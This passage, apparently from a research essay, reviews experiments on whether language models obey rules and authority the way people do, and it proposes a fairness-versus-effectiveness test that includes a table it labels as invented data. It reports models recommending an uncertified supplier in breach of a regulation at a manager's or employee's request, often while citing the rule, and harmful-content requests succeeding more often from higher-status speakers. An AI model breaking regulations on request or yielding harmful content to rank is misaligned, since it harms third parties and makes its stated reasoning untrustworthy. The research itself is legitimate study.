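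The label "legitimacy" overstates what the experiment tested. The experiment varied whether the rule sounded compulsory, but not how the state treated people, which is the subject of Tyler's account. The neutral wording quoted in the article doesn't mention certified suppliers. Someone who treats an optional rule as optional isn't questioning the state's right to make rules. Steady obedience to a command could equally come from assistant training, which rewards following instructions.

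Gemini complied less with a small fine than with no fine, falling from 100 to 34 per cent. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for. The tax experiment in 44 countries found a weaker human parallel, since enforcement by an untrusted authority slightly reduced students' willingness to pay for the common good. But in the small-fine condition, the model was also told that being caught was unlikely. Without that sentence a model might assume serious enforcement, so ordinary deterrence may explain part of the fall. The day-care study is also well known enough to be in the training text.

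The models deferred more to the company's staff than to the state. When a manager gave blanket permission to ignore the rule, compliance fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine. When an employee pleaded a deadline, with the rule worded neutrally and a small fine, no model complied more than 9 per cent of the time. In 96 per cent of more than 6,700 violations, the model mentioned the regulation and recommended the uncertified supplier anyway. A model can state a rule accurately and still break it, so its answers about why people obey are poor evidence of how it will behave.

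*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, August 2026) reported that the strength of an authority didn't predict conformity. The study simulated groups of 20 people in 100 scenarios, each about a policy such as a return to the office, and gave 16 of the 20 a private belief that the policy was wrong. The backing for the policy ranged over five levels, from a few peers mentioning it casually to an order from a chief executive or government. Across eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi-K2.7, average conformity was 88 per cent at the weakest level, 80 per cent at the second weakest and between those figures at the other three.

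YS says in the main text that authority has no significant effect. In his appendix, the differences between authority levels are significant when he pools all 800 runs (p = .005), but not in six of the eight models analysed separately. Conformity doesn't rise steadily with authority in either analysis, so his summary is fair. It is less clear whether models are really indifferent to authority. YS told the dissenters to try to fit in, which left little room for authority to increase conformity. Without that instruction and the hint that others agreed, conformity was still 52 to 92 per cent. He scored remarks by counting keywords and treated neutral ones as conforming. Each authority level also had its own 20 scenarios, so differences between the policies could hide a moderate effect.

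Status seems to matter a little when language models simulate a conversation between two people. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, gave six models paired roles such as principal and teacher or police captain and lieutenant. The higher-status speaker persuaded the other 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points more often than the lower-status speaker did. Requests for harmful content succeeded 2.0 to 3.7 points more often when the higher-status speaker made them. Both differences are in the same direction as in humans, and they show deference to rank, which doesn't require believing that the higher-ranked person is entitled to it.

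Models also yield to their peers for reasons that look social. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) had six models vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room after being told that other group members preferred the other fruit. Up to five of the six switched more often in conditions such as a named ballot or a vote that would affect later evaluations. Bito and colleagues call this "normative" conformity, a term from social psychology for going along to gain acceptance, which is closer to an instrumental motive than to the normative account of obedience.

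These experiments show that models respond to wording, fines, rank and company, and that the responses differ widely between models. None of the experiments varied whether an authority was fair, so they don't show whether a model would give more weight to being heard by an officer or to the officer's success in catching thieves.

### A test that would settle more

A better test would vary fairness and effectiveness separately in the same story. A resident sees a neighbour selling what look like stolen tools and considers calling the police. The local officers either listen to people and explain their decisions or brush them off, and they solve either most burglaries or hardly any, which gives four versions. The model rates how likely the resident is to call and whether residents ought to accept an officer's decision they disagree with. These are separate questions because the survey results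 differed for cooperation and obligation.

The table shows what the results might look like on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Invented data: willingness to call the police | Unfair, ineffective | Fair, ineffective | Unfair, effective | Fair, effective | Average gain from fairness | Average gain from effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Urdu | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

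In this example, fairness matters more in English and effectiveness matters more in Urdu. The Urdu row also fits the threshold explanation, since fairness adds only 0.4 points when the police are ineffective but 1.2 when they are effective. The Lahore survey couldn't test for this, but an experiment can, because the researcher can describe a competent police force to anyone.

The researcher would then compare each language's results with the coefficients from surveys in the matching country. The raw numbers aren't comparable, because a gain of 1.4 points depends on how rude the unfair officers in the stories are, while a survey coefficient depends on how much real opinions vary. But if every language uses the same stories, the researcher can compare the ratio of the two gains across languages and see whether effectiveness matters relatively more in the same places for models as for people.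 Giving the same stories to people in each country would be better still, and would also avoid the overlapping questions that distort the surveys.

Nine languages are too few, because with one ratio per language, the correlation between the models' ratios and the human ones would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant. Even with 25 languages, it would have to exceed about 0.40. The 2010 European survey would supply many of the countries, but not Ghana, Pakistan or China, so a researcher would need other surveys too. Ghana, Nigeria and Pakistan also do much of their official business in English, so the language of the story wouldn't identify the country. The test should therefore vary the named country separately from the language, which would also show whether the model had learned a way of responding or only a set of assumptions about foreigners.

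Several precautions follow from the earlier studies. Each story needs several independent translations, so that one odd phrase isn't mistaken for a cultural difference. The ends of the rating scale need labels in words, because Wang found that models given only numbers sometimes ranked countries backwards. Some versions should avoid words such as "respect", "fair" and "legitimate" and describe only what the officers do, so that the model is less likely to reproduce Tyler's theory. The researcher should report each model's results separately, because compliance differed by 46 points between models in the purchasing experiment. Where developers of open models also publish the version from before assistant training, the researcher could run both versions to see whether assistant training removes differences between languages, as Powdthavee suspects.

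Another version of the test would use real survey respondents. The researcher could tell a model how one person in the 2010 survey rated the fairness and effectiveness of the police, ask it to predict that person's sense of duty to obey, and repeat this for thousands of people in each country. Regressing the predictions on the ratings would give coefficients to compare with the real ones. This would show how well the model has learned the human pattern, which concerns the third step, not the fifth. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), which uses European Social Survey data to generate answers that are coherent across a whole questionnaire, warns that synthetic responses must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions.

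The fifth step needs a task in which the model acts. In a variation on the purchasing experiment, the model would first raise an objection with a regulator, which would reject it in every run. In some runs the regulator would consider the objection and explain its decision, and in others it would give no reason. The researcher would also vary how often the regulator catches violations, then record which supplier the model chooses. If the explanation changed the model's choice and the conversation never mentioned "procedural justice", recitation would be a less likely cause.

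If the models' ratios varied from country to country as the human ones do, that would be good evidence that they had learned the differences. If the ratio were close to the American one in every language, that would suggest they had learned mainly one society's version. If the stories produced the human pattern but the regulator's conduct made no difference to the purchases, the models would have learned that people respond this way without coming to respond this way themselves. A model that behaved the same way under fair and unfair regulators might also just be following instructions very reliably.

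Instrumental motives for compliance are harder to test in a model than in a person, because a model has no money or property of its own at stake. A resident of Accra who calls the police wants her own property back, and a driver in Lahore pays his own fine. In the purchasing experiment, by contrast, the fine fell on Penny's employer. When a model gives weight to results, it does so on behalf of the person or company it is working for.
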